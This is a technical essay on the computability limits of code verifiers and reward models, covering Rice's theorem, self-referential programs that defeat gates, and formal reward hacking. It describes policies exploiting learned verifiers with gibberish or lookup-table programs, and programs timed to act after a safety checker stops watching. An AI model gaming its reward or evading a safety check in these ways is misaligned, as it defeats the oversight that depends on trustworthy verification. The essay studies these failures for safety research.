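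For a verifier with bugs, the guarantee becomes s ≥ r − w, where w is the probability that the policy writes a wrong program that the verifier accepts. If no ordinary program triggers a bug, w may be almost zero when training starts, but training can raise it if the policy happens to trigger the bug and earns a reward. Developers can fix these bugs, and Rice's theorem doesn't imply that a proof checker must have any.

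## Does the theorem apply to the programs a model actually writes?

Rice's theorem covers every program in a general-purpose language, including programs that simulate an arbitrary machine before doing anything useful. Models write short programs that must finish within a time limit, and most resemble programs that people write. Limits on time and length put a task outside the theorem but rarely make correctness easier to check, although a narrower programming language can make checking very easy. A verifier can be accurate on a model's usual programs without being sound, but training the model can destroy that accuracy.

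### Time limits and length limits

The property "passes these 20 tests within ten seconds each" is decidable, because a verifier can run the program on each test and stop it after ten seconds. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to this property, because it depends on running time and so isn't semantic.

A program can pass 20 tests within the time limit without being correct. A theorem in *The Self-Improvement Problem* has the same limitation. If running time and the number of proposed changes are both bounded, exhaustive search finds an improvement whenever the proposals include one, but "improvement" here means a higher score within the time limit.

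A time limit makes correctness decidable if the specification allows only finitely many inputs, because the verifier can try them all. A function of one 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which take about 72 minutes to check at a microsecond each. For a function of two 64-bit integers, the check would take about 10²² years even at a billion inputs per second. For a function that takes lists of any length, checking every input would never end.

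Models also have a maximum output length, so each can write only finitely many programs. For any finite set of programs, some algorithm decides correctness by looking up the right verdicts in a table. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) makes the same point about halting. A finite string of bits lists the right answers for all programs up to a given size, though we may not know which string it is. So Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a perfect verifier for programs of at most 1,000 characters.

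This reply is correct but weak. There are about 10¹⁹⁷⁸ strings of 1,000 printable characters, so nobody could store the whole table. Some entries would also be very hard to fill in. For example, a few lines of Python can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If we put this search in front of a sorting routine, the program sorts lists only if the search succeeds, so its entry in the table depends on whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

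*Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) measures how much information such a table contains. Let H be the number of programs of at most n bits that eventually halt. If we knew H, we could fill in the whole table for halting by running all the programs in parallel until H of them had stopped, because the rest never will. H takes about n bits to write down, and the paper shows that no program much shorter than n bits can output it.

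To see why, suppose a much shorter program could output H. We could extend it to find all the programs of at most n bits that halt, collect their outputs, and print some string that isn't among them. If the original program was short enough, the extended one would still have at most n bits. It would then print a string that no program of at most n bits prints, which is a contradiction.

No single algorithm can produce the table for every n, because the algorithm together with n would be a far shorter description of H. A perfect verifier exists for each length limit, but no general method can build them all.

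### Programs that always halt

Some languages accept only programs that halt on every input. This doesn't make correctness decidable either, as an earlier section showed with a sorting program. The same trick works for arithmetic. Suppose a program must return x³ − 2x + 1 for every whole number x. For any machine M, we can write:

```
value = x**3 - 2*x + 1
run M for |x| steps
if M has stopped: return value + 1
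return value
```

This program always halts, and it is correct exactly when M never halts. If M halts after a million steps, the program gives the right answer for every x between −999,999 and 999,999 and the wrong answer for every other x.

Many natural questions about a program remain undecidable even if it uses only loops whose number of passes is fixed before they start. The functions that such programs compute are called primitive recursive. Rice's theorem is false for programs in this restricted form, as *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) points out, but it is still undecidable whether a program ever returns the same output for two different inputs. A search through pairs of inputs will eventually find a repeat if there is one, but no algorithm can always confirm that there isn't. Whether every possible output occurs is harder still, because in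 general a search can't confirm either answer.

Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, cites a classical theorem that helps explain this. For programs that halt on every input, if an algorithm can decide a property of the function a program computes by reading the program, then an algorithm can also decide it just by running the program on inputs of its choice. The second algorithm must answer after finitely many runs, so it can't rule out that a program that was right on those inputs is wrong on another. Hoyrup works out exactly which properties are decidable for primitive recursive functions and other restricted classes.

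Guaranteed termination does have the advantage that if a program is wrong, a tester who tries every input in turn will eventually see a wrong output. A program in an unrestricted language may instead fail by running forever, and the tester can't confirm this by waiting, because the program might still halt later.

### A language in which four tests are enough

A stronger restriction solves the problem completely. Suppose that the policy may write only polynomials of degree at most 3, that is, expressions of the form ax³ + bx² + cx + d. The specification is still x³ − 2x + 1, and the verifier runs four tests:

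| x | Required output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 22 |

These tests decide correctness on all inputs. If a polynomial passes, the difference between it and x³ − 2x + 1 has degree at most 3 and equals zero at 0, 1, 2 and 3. A polynomial of degree at most 3 can't have four zeros unless it is zero everywhere, so the program agrees with the specification everywhere. The verifier is therefore both sound and complete for this language. Three tests would not be enough, because 2x³ − 3x² + 1 also gives 1, 0 and 5 at the first three inputs but gives 28 instead of 22 at x = 3.

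In Python, the same four tests accept this wrong program:

```
return {0: 1, 1: 0, 2: 5, 3: 22}.get(x, 0)
```

It stores the four expected answers and returns 0 for everything else, including x = 4, where the right answer is 57.

A trainer who wants the policy to write Python can build the restriction into the verifier, which then runs the four tests only if the program is a single return statement containing a polynomial of degree at most 3. This verifier is sound even though Python is a general-purpose language, because it rejects the lookup table without running it. It also rejects correct programs in any other form, such as one that computes x³ with a loop.

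This is an old method in software testing. Zhu et al. (1997), a survey of ways to judge whether a set of tests is adequate, attributes it to William Howden, who called it algebraic testing. If no variable has a power above k, k + 1 tests are enough for one variable, and (k + 1)ⁿ well-chosen tests are enough for n variables. For three variables with powers up to 3, 64 tests are enough.

Howden's method requires us to know in advance that the program computes such a polynomial. It gets harder to apply when a program uses different formulas for different inputs. The survey's example is an invoice program with discounts for orders above £200, orders above £1,000 and orders of more than 30 units of one product. These discounts divide the possible orders into six regions, each with its own formula. A tester has to check every formula and the borders between regions. According to the survey, such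 methods are too complicated for software with complex inputs, and some of them make sense only for numbers.

### Tests against likely mistakes

A tester may know something about the mistakes a programmer is likely to make without knowing the exact form of the program. In *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* (1996), Bergadano and Gunetti use this knowledge to choose tests, developing an idea that Budd and Angluin analysed in 1982.

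The tester starts with a program P and a set of alternatives, which are other programs the programmer might have written. A set of tests is adequate if every alternative that matches P's outputs on those tests also matches them on all other inputs. Suppose at least one alternative is correct. If P passes an adequate set of tests, it matches that correct program on the tests and therefore on every input, so P is correct.

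Bergadano and Gunetti also describe how to find the tests. A learning algorithm searches for an alternative that agrees with P on all the tests so far. If the alternative differs from P on some other input, that input becomes a new test. If it is equivalent to P, the procedure removes it from the set. This repeats until no remaining alternative agrees with P on all the tests. In one example, the program checks whether an item is in a list, and the tester describes 16 possible versions.

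Bergadano and Gunetti prove that this procedure produces an adequate set of tests if the set of alternatives is finite and one can decide whether two programs in it are equivalent. Equivalence is undecidable in general, so their system stops searching for a difference between two programs after a limited time.

We can apply the same idea to a code reward by collecting wrong programs that the policy tends to write and comparing them with a reference solution. Each wrong program fails on at least one input, so 50 of them need at most 50 tests, though finding the right inputs may be difficult. This is a sensible way to improve a test suite, but it guarantees only that the tests reject the collected programs. A policy can still pass all 50 tests by writing a lookup table that isn't in the collection.

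### A sound verifier for almost everything a policy writes

A fixed policy writes some programs much more often than others, so a verifier can be sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong program, and still rarely reject a correct program that the policy writes. For any specification, any probability distribution over programs and any ε above 0, there is a sound verifier whose probability of a false rejection is at most ε.

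To prove this, list all the correct programs as c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, and let pᵢ be the probability that the policy writes cᵢ. (If there are only finitely many, the verifier can store them all.) The probabilities add up to the policy's success rate, which is at most 1, so for some k the probabilities after pₖ add up to at most ε. Let the verifier store the texts of c₁ to cₖ and accept only exact copies of them. It always halts, it accepts only correct programs, and it falsely rejects with probability at most ε.

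For example, suppose that 60% of the programs a policy writes are correct, and that 1,000 particular correct programs account for 59% of everything it writes. A verifier that accepts only those 1,000 wrongly rejects 1% of the policy's programs.

The proof is non-constructive. It shows that the right list exists, but writing it down would require knowing which programs are correct, which is what the verifier was meant to determine. No other proof could provide a general method for constructing the verifier. Suppose an algorithm could take any policy and produce a sound verifier with a false rejection probability of at most 1/2. Given any program p, we could apply the algorithm to a policy that always writes p. If p is correct, the verifier has to accept it, because rejecting it would make the false rejection probability 1. If p is wrong, the verifier has to reject it, because it is sound.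 We could then decide whether any program is correct, which is impossible.

This only rules out an automatic method that works for every policy. People can still build such verifiers for particular tasks.

### Halting for almost all programs

Several papers study whether one algorithm could solve the halting problem for most programs, without considering any particular policy. The best-known positive result is in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013). The paper is about Turing machines, simple model computers with a head that moves left and right along a tape, reading and writing 0s and 1s. A program is a table specifying what the machine does in each of n states. The paper gives a fast algorithm that decides halting for a share of the n-state programs that approaches 100% as n grows.

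The algorithm works because the tape has a left end. When a randomly chosen program enters a state for the first time, the head is equally likely to move left or right. As long as the program keeps entering new states, the head moves like a random walk, which eventually reaches the left end with probability 1. The head then falls off the tape and the computation stops. With enough states, this almost always happens before any state repeats, so the algorithm only has to run the program for n steps.

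The argument fails if the tape is infinite in both directions, because the head can't fall off. For such machines, Hamkins and Miasnikov can decide only a fixed share of cases, the roughly 13.5% of large programs that never halt because they contain no instruction to do so. They call this dependence on the type of machine unsatisfactory. They similarly warn that if we counted C++ texts with syntax errors as programs that do nothing, almost every "program" would be trivial, and we would learn nothing about the rest.

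Valmari calls this kind of problem "an anomaly stealing the result" and invents a language called SpaciousC++ to illustrate it. A SpaciousC++ program runs as normal C++ if the first half of its text is blank spaces, and otherwise halts immediately. One can write any C++ program in this language by adding spaces. An algorithm that counts the spaces can decide halting for almost every long program, but not for any of the programs that run as C++.

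Bienvenu and colleagues get the opposite result for what they call optimal languages, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest one in any other language. This rules out languages like SpaciousC++, which waste half of every program. They prove that every algorithm for the halting problem fails on some positive share of the programs up to any large enough length, counting no answer as a failure. They also prove that there is a single positive error rate that no algorithm can stay below permanently as programs get longer. Choosing answers partly at random does not help.

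This is because an algorithm with very few errors would give a close estimate of H, the number of programs that halt. A short correction would then give H exactly, so H would have a description much shorter than n bits, which is impossible. But for any positive error rate we choose, some algorithm stays below it at infinitely many lengths, so the results are mixed even in optimal languages.

These results don't apply directly to code models, because they give equal weight to every program of a certain size, whereas a model gives almost all of its probability to a tiny, unusual share of them. The errors of a model trained on human code needn't resemble the errors in a random text. We therefore have to measure a verifier's accuracy on the programs the model actually writes.

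### Training changes which programs are typical

Even a very accurate measurement applies only to the policy we measured, and training changes the policy.

A verifier could also store a list of the policy's most common wrong programs and accept everything else. It would never reject a correct program, and by the same proof as before, a long enough list makes its probability of a false acceptance as small as we like. This verifier and the sound one, which stores a list of correct programs, could each be 99% accurate on the original policy's programs. But if training leads the policy to write wrong programs that aren't on the list of wrong programs, this verifier accepts them all, while the sound one still rejects them.

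Whether this happens depends partly on how hard the task is. Suppose a policy writes a correct program in one of every 10,000 attempts, and in one of every 100 it writes a wrong program that the verifier accepts. Although the verifier judges 99% of attempts correctly, about 99% of the rewarded programs are wrong, so training will mostly make the wrong programs more common.

Best-of-N selection has a similar effect. A model writes N programs, and the verifier picks the one with the highest score. Suppose one in 1,000 of the model's programs is wrong but outscores every correct one. The chance of picking such a program is 0.1% when N is 1 and about 87% when N is 2,048, because the verifier will pick one if at least one appears among the N.

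In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) measured this effect in a toy setting. Programs are short sequences drawn from six operations on whole numbers: add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, negate and square. The task is to match a hidden program of four operations, and the true reward is the share of eight test inputs on which the two programs' outputs agree. The learned verifier predicts this reward without running the program, using its length and how often each operation and each pair of neighbouring operations occurs. It is a simple regression fitted to 1,000 scored examples per task.

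The experiment compared this learned verifier with one that runs the programs and picks the one with the highest true reward. With one candidate, both gave an average true reward of 0.079, since there was no choice to make. With 2,048 candidates, running the programs gave 0.831. The learned verifier's picks improved up to about 512 candidates and then got worse, ending at 0.104, even though the scores it gave them kept rising.

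Reddy M and Karmakar define "Soundness-under-Pressure" as the true reward of the learned verifier's pick divided by that of the best available program. It fell from 1.00 with one candidate to 0.64 with 16, 0.40 with 128 and 0.13 with 2,048. This ratio doesn't measure soundness in the usual sense of never accepting a wrong program. It equals 1 with one candidate however bad the verifier is, and most of the later fall comes from improvement in the best available program. At 2,048 candidates, the learned verifier's picks were still slightly better than random ones, but they were worse than its picks from 512, which is a clearer sign of damage than the fall in the ratio.

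In a larger replication, with ten operations and about 10 billion possible programs, the true reward with a similarly simple verifier levelled off instead of collapsing. With a stronger learned verifier, it was still rising at 4,096 candidates, although it reached only 59% of the available reward. A better verifier can therefore remain useful when selecting among more candidates, at least up to that number.

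Reddy M and Karmakar also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on Python problems. The reward came from a learned verifier that again used only the text of the code. Over 400 training steps, the average verifier score rose from 0.442 to 0.615. The reward from running the tests rose to a peak of 0.617 and then fell to 0.063, as the model learned to write very short, useless programs. When the researchers kept refitting the verifier to test results from a tenth of the model's recent programs, the test reward ended at 0.397, compared with 0.460 when the model was trained on the test reward directly. These figures come from one run of each kind, but they show that a learned verifier's accuracy can collapse during training and that fresh test results can prevent much of the damage.

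A more accurate verifier isn't always safer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems, using fixed rules to compare its answers with the known ones. When the rules rejected an answer, a second language model judged it. The researchers fine-tuned one of these second models to judge more accurately. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it then recognised 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

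After about 450 training iterations with the fine-tuned verifier, the reward suddenly rose while the answers got much worse, according to GPT-4o, used as an independent judge. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The verifier was less accurate before fine-tuning, but training with that version produced a better final model, which averaged 57.3 on mathematics tests compared with 55.6 with the fine-tuned version.

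But the original verifier had the same weakness. In direct tests, empty symbols such as "{" fooled it 23.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned version. The policy never learned to exploit this during training, and Huang and colleagues suspect the policy wasn't strong enough. Another verifier, which gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, resisted nearly all such attacks, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training. An unsound verifier can therefore work well for a whole training run, but it may still fail in a longer run or with a more capable policy.

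A sound verifier can't fail in this way. Accuracy is an average over the programs that a policy writes, so training can change it, but soundness doesn't depend on the policy. A sound verifier can become less accurate only by rejecting more correct programs. The rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested are an approximate example. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and more when stronger models wrote the answers.

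## What changes if a program can run the verifier that judges it?

A program that contains the verifier's code can run it on the program's own text, then behave so that the verdict is wrong. Every verifier that always halts misjudges some program of this kind. But a sound verifier errs only by rejecting a correct program, so self-reference doesn't force it to reward an incorrect one.

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, describes a program that runs a virus detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector clears it. The detector is wrong either way, because the program is harmless if flagged and spreads if cleared. Cohen concludes that no detector is always right, and that every detector lets some virus through. The second claim doesn't follow, because a detector that flags every program lets no virus through.

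### Gates and scores

*The Self-Improvement Problem*, from October 2026, develops the argument in the case of AI agents that propose changes to themselves, such as a patch to their own code. The current agent is a program p, and its proposed replacement is a program q. A gate is an algorithm that takes p and q, always halts, and either approves or rejects the change. It could be a test suite, a reward model or an automated reviewer.

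A score J measures how good a program really is. J doesn't have to be computable. Changing program p to program q is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). A gate is sound if it approves only improvements and complete if it approves all of them.

The first theorem uses a simple score J, which is 1 if a program halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. Then a program q is an improvement on p exactly when q outputs 1 on input 0. With p fixed, the gate is a verifier V for the specification "return 1 on input 0".

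### How a program can obtain its own text

To run V on itself, a program needs a copy of its own text. It can't store the whole text, because it would then be longer than itself. Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem provides a way around this.

Sipser, in *Recursion Theorem and Logic*, a lecture at MIT, illustrates the trick in English. Take an instruction to write a phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks, and let the phrase be that same instruction. Anyone who follows it reproduces the entire text. The same trick works in Python:

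```
s = 's = %r\nq = s %% s\nprint(0 if V(q) else 1)'
q = s % s
print(0 if V(q) else 1)
```

The first line stores a template for the program, in which `%r` marks a gap. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template, which produces the exact text of all three lines. The third line runs V on that text and prints 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects. V is a function that the program can call. To make the program self-contained, we would add V's code to both the program and the template.

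The general theorem is that for any algorithm f that turns program texts into program texts, there is a program q such that q and f(q) compute the same function.

### No gate is both sound and complete

The proof of Theorem 1 in *The Self-Improvement Problem* has four steps:

1. For any program text e, let f(e) be a program that runs V on e, then outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects.
2. By the recursion theorem, some program q computes the same function as f(q). So q outputs 0 if V accepts q, and 1 if V rejects q.
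3. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is wrong, so V is not sound.
4. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is correct, so V is not complete.

The program f(q) always halts because V does, so q also halts and always outputs 0 or 1. The proof assistant Lean has checked this theorem and the paper's two other main theorems.

The paper acknowledges that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, because improving on a fixed p is a non-trivial semantic property. The same proof works for any score that depends only on the function a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. The paper adds an explicit program on which a given gate fails. The sorting program T\*, which every sound verifier misses, is a similar example.

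### What this costs a reward

If V is sound, it can't accept q, because q would then be wrong. So V rejects q, which makes q correct. The construction has produced one false rejection and no reward for a wrong program. The false rejection hardly matters for training, because a policy can earn the reward with a program that prints 1.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies the same construction to a gatekeeper that checks code from an AI assistant. A program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. A sound gatekeeper can never issue that certificate, so the program never performs the action and is therefore safe.

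Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of four simple certifiers, 64 to 409 characters long. Each program was about 940 characters longer than its certifier. None of the programs obtained a certificate, and none performed the forbidden action within 100,000 steps.

An unsound verifier can accept an unsafe program, which is a more harmful error than rejecting a safe one. One of the checkers in Pérez-Acle's simulations runs a program for half of its time limit and permits it if nothing forbidden has happened by then. The program written against this checker waits for the verdict, then performs the forbidden action in the remaining time. A verifier that treats a timeout as a failure would have rejected the program.

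### Random, hidden and learned verifiers

Adding randomness to the gate doesn't remove the limit. Suppose a gate may flip coins, and we require only that it approve each improvement with probability at least 2/3 and anything else with probability at most 1/3. According to Proposition 1 of *The Self-Improvement Problem*, no gate that halts on every sequence of coin flips can meet this requirement.

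The proof turns the random gate into a deterministic one. Because the gate always halts, it can flip only finitely many coins on a given program. An algorithm can try every sequence of flips and calculate the exact probability of approval. For example, if the gate flips three coins and approves on six of the eight sequences, the probability is 75%. The algorithm approves the program if the probability is at least 50%. The algorithm would then be a sound and complete deterministic gate, which Theorem 1 rules out.

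The 2/3 requirement applies to every program separately. A judge can be right on 99% of the programs a policy writes without contradicting the result, since it may be wrong nearly every time on the rest.

The theorems also cover a language model used as a judge. With fixed weights and a maximum output length, the model is an algorithm that always halts, and sampling from it is a form of coin flipping. According to Pérez-Acle's analysis, a learned classifier must make a mistake or abstain on some program of about its own size. The weights of a judge with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is more than a policy can write in an answer. The policy's program would have to read the weights from a disk or call the judge over a network.

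Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a policy to construct q, but q still exists and the gate is still wrong about it. A gate that remembers earlier decisions is also wrong about some program for each state of its memory. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a human, because the paper models gates as algorithms. They don't establish how well a human would do, and human reviewers can make both kinds of error.

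### Finding just one improvement

In training or self-improvement, it could be enough to pick one good program from a list, without judging every program correctly. Theorem 2 of *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that no algorithm can always pick a good one either.

A searcher S receives the current agent p and the code of a program E that lists proposals. S must always halt and return either a proposal from the list or "none". We want S to return only improvements, and to return one whenever the list contains one.

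To defeat S, let the first proposal on E's list be a program q, and let every other proposal be p itself. The program q runs S on E's code, then outputs 0 if S chose q and 1 otherwise. The recursion theorem allows E and q to refer to each other. If S chooses q, q outputs 0 and S has returned a bad proposal. If S doesn't choose q, q outputs 1 and is the only improvement on the list, so S has missed it.

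A searcher that never returns a bad proposal must therefore return "none" here. Again, the cost of soundness is a missed improvement.

### How time limits block the construction

If a verifier judged q by running it, q would run the verifier, which would run q again, and so on without end. The verifier has to halt, so it needs a time limit.

Suppose the verifier runs a program on input 0 for at most T steps and accepts only if the program outputs 1 within that time. Let q be a program that runs this verifier on q itself and outputs 1 if the verifier rejects. If q finished within T steps, its run would include a complete run of the verifier, which would include a complete run of q and some further steps. The run of q would then be longer than itself, which is impossible. So q times out and the verifier rejects it, even though q eventually outputs 1.

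This is a false rejection under the original score, but it is correct under a bounded score, which counts only answers given within T steps. Theorem 3 of *The Self-Improvement Problem* is the exhaustive-search result mentioned earlier, which also needs a limit on the time to generate each proposal. If each proposal takes one second to generate and one second to run, searching 1,000 proposals takes about 33 minutes.

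In this example, q cannot prove the verifier wrong because running the verifier takes longer than q is allowed. Pérez-Acle proves a converse. If a checker is always right about whether a program performs a forbidden action within T steps, then for some short program it must take a number of steps roughly proportional to T. Otherwise the program could run the checker on itself and use the remaining time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

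Pérez-Acle wrote such a program against each of eight checkers in simulations with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran programs for the full time limit was right at every limit. The other seven, including a coin flip and a search of the code for the forbidden operation, were wrong every time.

This lower bound hardly constrains a test suite, which has to run the program anyway. It matters more for a judge that only reads the code, since reading may take much less time than the program is allowed to run. Such a judge can still be sound, but it can't also accept every correct program.

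A time limit on each run doesn't help if the specification covers inputs of every size and longer inputs get more time. The sorting program T\* takes advantage of this by simulating V's judgement of T\* for as many steps as the list has items. Even if V needs a billion steps, the simulation finishes on any list with at least a billion items.

If V is a test suite that uses only short lists, it will accept T\* and reward a wrong program, because T\* sorts any list that is too short for V to finish. This failure doesn't require self-reference, since a program that returns an empty list whenever the input has more than a billion items would pass the same tests.

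### A rising score can hide a decline

The guarantee in Theorem 3 is only about the bounded score. Proposition 2 of *The Self-Improvement Problem* gives a series of updates in which the bounded score rises every time and the true score falls every time. With six tasks, the series is:

| Program | Correct within the time limit (bounded score) | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Correct in total (true score) |
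|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow solution fast and breaks another slow one. The gate can't detect the break because it already counted that one as a failure. None of these programs runs the gate or contains its code.

The true score never falls below the bounded score, because every answer counted as correct within the time limit is also correct without one. But as with any sound verifier, success above that minimum can disappear as reward rises. Whether this loss matters depends on how the program is used. If nobody would wait for the slow answers, p₃ is better than p₀.

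The paper recommends occasionally re-evaluating with a larger time limit. In this example, the slow solutions take only slightly more than T steps, so a slightly larger limit would reveal the loss. It is an open problem how fast such a decline can be when the policy adapts to the re-evaluation schedule.

### How far this reaches into training

The construction works only if q obtains the verifier's exact verdict before q's time runs out. This is usually difficult in ordinary training on code. If the verifier is a test suite with a time limit, a program that tries to run the whole suite on itself will time out and fail. If the verifier is a large model, the program needs access to the model's weights or a connection to the model.

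*The Self-Improvement Problem* points out that a policy can also learn to predict a gate from its past decisions or comments. Reinforcement learning always provides this feedback, since every reward reveals a verdict. But the proof needs the actual verdict. If q wrongly predicts that V will accept it, q outputs 0 and V correctly rejects it. A policy with an imperfect model of the verifier may find other weaknesses, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

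The policy also has no reason to write q. Its reward depends only on the verdict, so it gains nothing by making the verdict wrong. If a policy could run the verifier, it would do better to try many programs and submit one that the verifier accepts. With an unsound verifier, this search could produce a lot of reward hacking, but the search doesn't depend on Kleene's theorem or on undecidability.

Programs not designed to fool a checker rarely cause this kind of trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and, after setting aside those whose status was unclear, found that 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle describes the obstruction as "adversarial rather than typical". Programs from a trained policy may fall between random and adversarial ones, because training favours whatever the verifier accepts,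 even without any intent to fool it.

### Is this a model of evaluator hacking?

*The Self-Improvement Problem* presents q as the formal counterpart of "evaluator hacking", in which a system optimises for the gate's approval instead of the intended goal. The paper also says it proves a folklore claim, that nobody can prevent such hacking if whatever proposes the changes can model the gate.

The theorems prove only that every gate makes at least one of two errors, false acceptance or false rejection, and false rejection isn't a form of hacking. The paper equates soundness with "no reward hacking" and notes that a gate can be sound by rejecting everything or by requiring a proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine takes the second approach, rewriting its own code only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility. So hacking is avoidable in principle, even when the policy has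 a complete description of the gate, if we accept that the gate will miss some improvements.

The theorems do rule out fixing both errors by specifying the goal better. Even if J captured exactly what we wanted, no gate could approve every improvement and nothing else.

The resemblance between q and real hacks is also limited. A policy that hacks its reward produces programs that the verifier accepts, but q makes the verdict wrong whether the verifier accepts or rejects it, and it gets no reward from a sound verifier. q also changes its own output rather than the verdict, unlike a program that tampers with its grader.

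## Can a computable code reward be unhackable in the formal sense?

If the policy may write any program and mix programs in any proportions, only a constant reward is unhackable in the formal sense. But the formal definition counts some surprising things as hacking, and a reward can be hackable under it even if it never gives credit to an incorrect program.

### The definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which measures what we want, with a proxy reward, which the policy trains on. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that switching from π to π′ raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward:

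J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. Both inequalities are strict, so a switch that lowers the true reward and leaves the proxy unchanged doesn't count.

Whether a pair is hackable depends on which policies we allow. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values all three equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces a hack. To raise the proxy, the robot must clean at least one more of those two rooms, and it can lose at most the kitchen, so the true reward cannot fall.

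### Policies that act at random

That second proxy becomes hackable once the robot may act at random. If the robot cleans only the kitchen, the proxy is 0 and the true reward is 1. If it instead cleans only the attic with probability 1/2 and otherwise does nothing, the proxy and the true reward both average 0.5. Switching from the first policy to the second is a hack because it raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

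Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They call a reward trivial if it gives all policies the same value, and two rewards equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, the set also contains every policy with close enough action probabilities. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the set of allowed policies contains an open set, two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable with respect to each other only if they are equivalent.

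The proof is simplest when we allow every mixture of two policies. Suppose a non-trivial pair of rewards is unhackable. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. Mixing these two in different proportions gives a scale from worst to best, and under each reward, any other policy π scores the same as some mixture on that scale. Suppose π has the same true reward as the mixture with 40% of the best policy, but the same proxy reward as the mixture with 60%. The 50% mixture then has a higher true reward than π and a lower proxy reward, so switching from the mixture to π is a hack. For the pair to be unhackable, π must therefore match the same mixture under both rewards, so the two rewards must rank all policies identically.

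Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the policies within a fixed distance of the best one contain an open set. The set of nearly deterministic policies also contains one.

### Combining the definition with Rice's theorem

This theorem doesn't apply directly to the set of all programs, which is infinite. But we can derive a similar result from the definition and Rice's theorem. The derivation below is not a published result.

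Suppose a specification depends only on a program's input-output behavior, and some programs meet it while others don't. Let the true reward be 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, so a policy's average true reward is its success rate. Let the proxy V be an algorithm that halts on every program in a general-purpose language and returns a rational number. Allow every finite mixture of programs as a policy, and suppose V is formally unhackable.

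1. V must pay the same for all wrong programs. Suppose a wrong program a earned more than a wrong program b. Compare a policy that always writes a with one that usually writes b but occasionally writes a correct program. If "occasionally" is rare enough, the second policy still earns less, but it has a higher success rate. Switching from it to the first policy is a hack.
2. V must pay the same for all correct programs. Suppose a correct program a earned more than a correct program b. Switching from always writing b to usually writing a, with a small enough chance of a wrong program, would raise the reward and lower the success rate.
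3. V can't pay more for wrong programs than for correct ones, because switching from a correct program to a wrong one would then be a hack.
4. So V is either constant or pays one amount for correct programs and a smaller amount for wrong ones. In the second case, we could decide whether any program is correct by computing V, which Rice's theorem rules out.

Hence no non-constant computable code reward is formally unhackable.

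As an example of step 1, suppose the reward is the share of ten tests that a program passes. One wrong program passes six tests and another passes five. A policy that always writes the first has an expected reward of 0.6 and never succeeds. A policy that writes the second 90% of the time and a correct program 10% of the time succeeds more often but has a lower expected reward, 0.55.

The result also covers proof checkers and language models used as judges, but it depends on allowing all programs. If we limit program length, the first three steps still hold, so an unhackable reward must be constant or separate correct programs from wrong ones perfectly. But Rice's theorem no longer rules out perfect separation, because a finite table could contain all the verdicts. In the language of polynomials of degree at most 3, four tests are a sound and complete verifier, so the reward they give is formally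 unhackable and easy to compute.

### A hack without a false acceptance

Suppose a sound verifier judges two policies:

| | Correct and accepted | Correct but rejected | Wrong and rejected | Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.9 |
| **After** | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Switching from the first policy to the second raises the reward and lowers the success rate, so it is a hack by the formal definition, even though the verifier never rewards a wrong program. The success rate falls because the second policy no longer writes correct programs that the verifier doesn't reward.

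Reward and success differ only because of the verifier's errors. If reward rises while success falls, the policy must be writing more wrong programs that the verifier accepts, fewer correct programs that it rejects, or both. A sound verifier accepts no wrong programs, so only the second change is possible.

Moya and colleagues mostly study the opposite case, where the verifier accepts every correct answer and every hack involves more false acceptances. In an appendix, they also allow false rejections. Total correctness can then fall even as false acceptances become rarer, if rejected correct answers decline faster than accepted ones increase.

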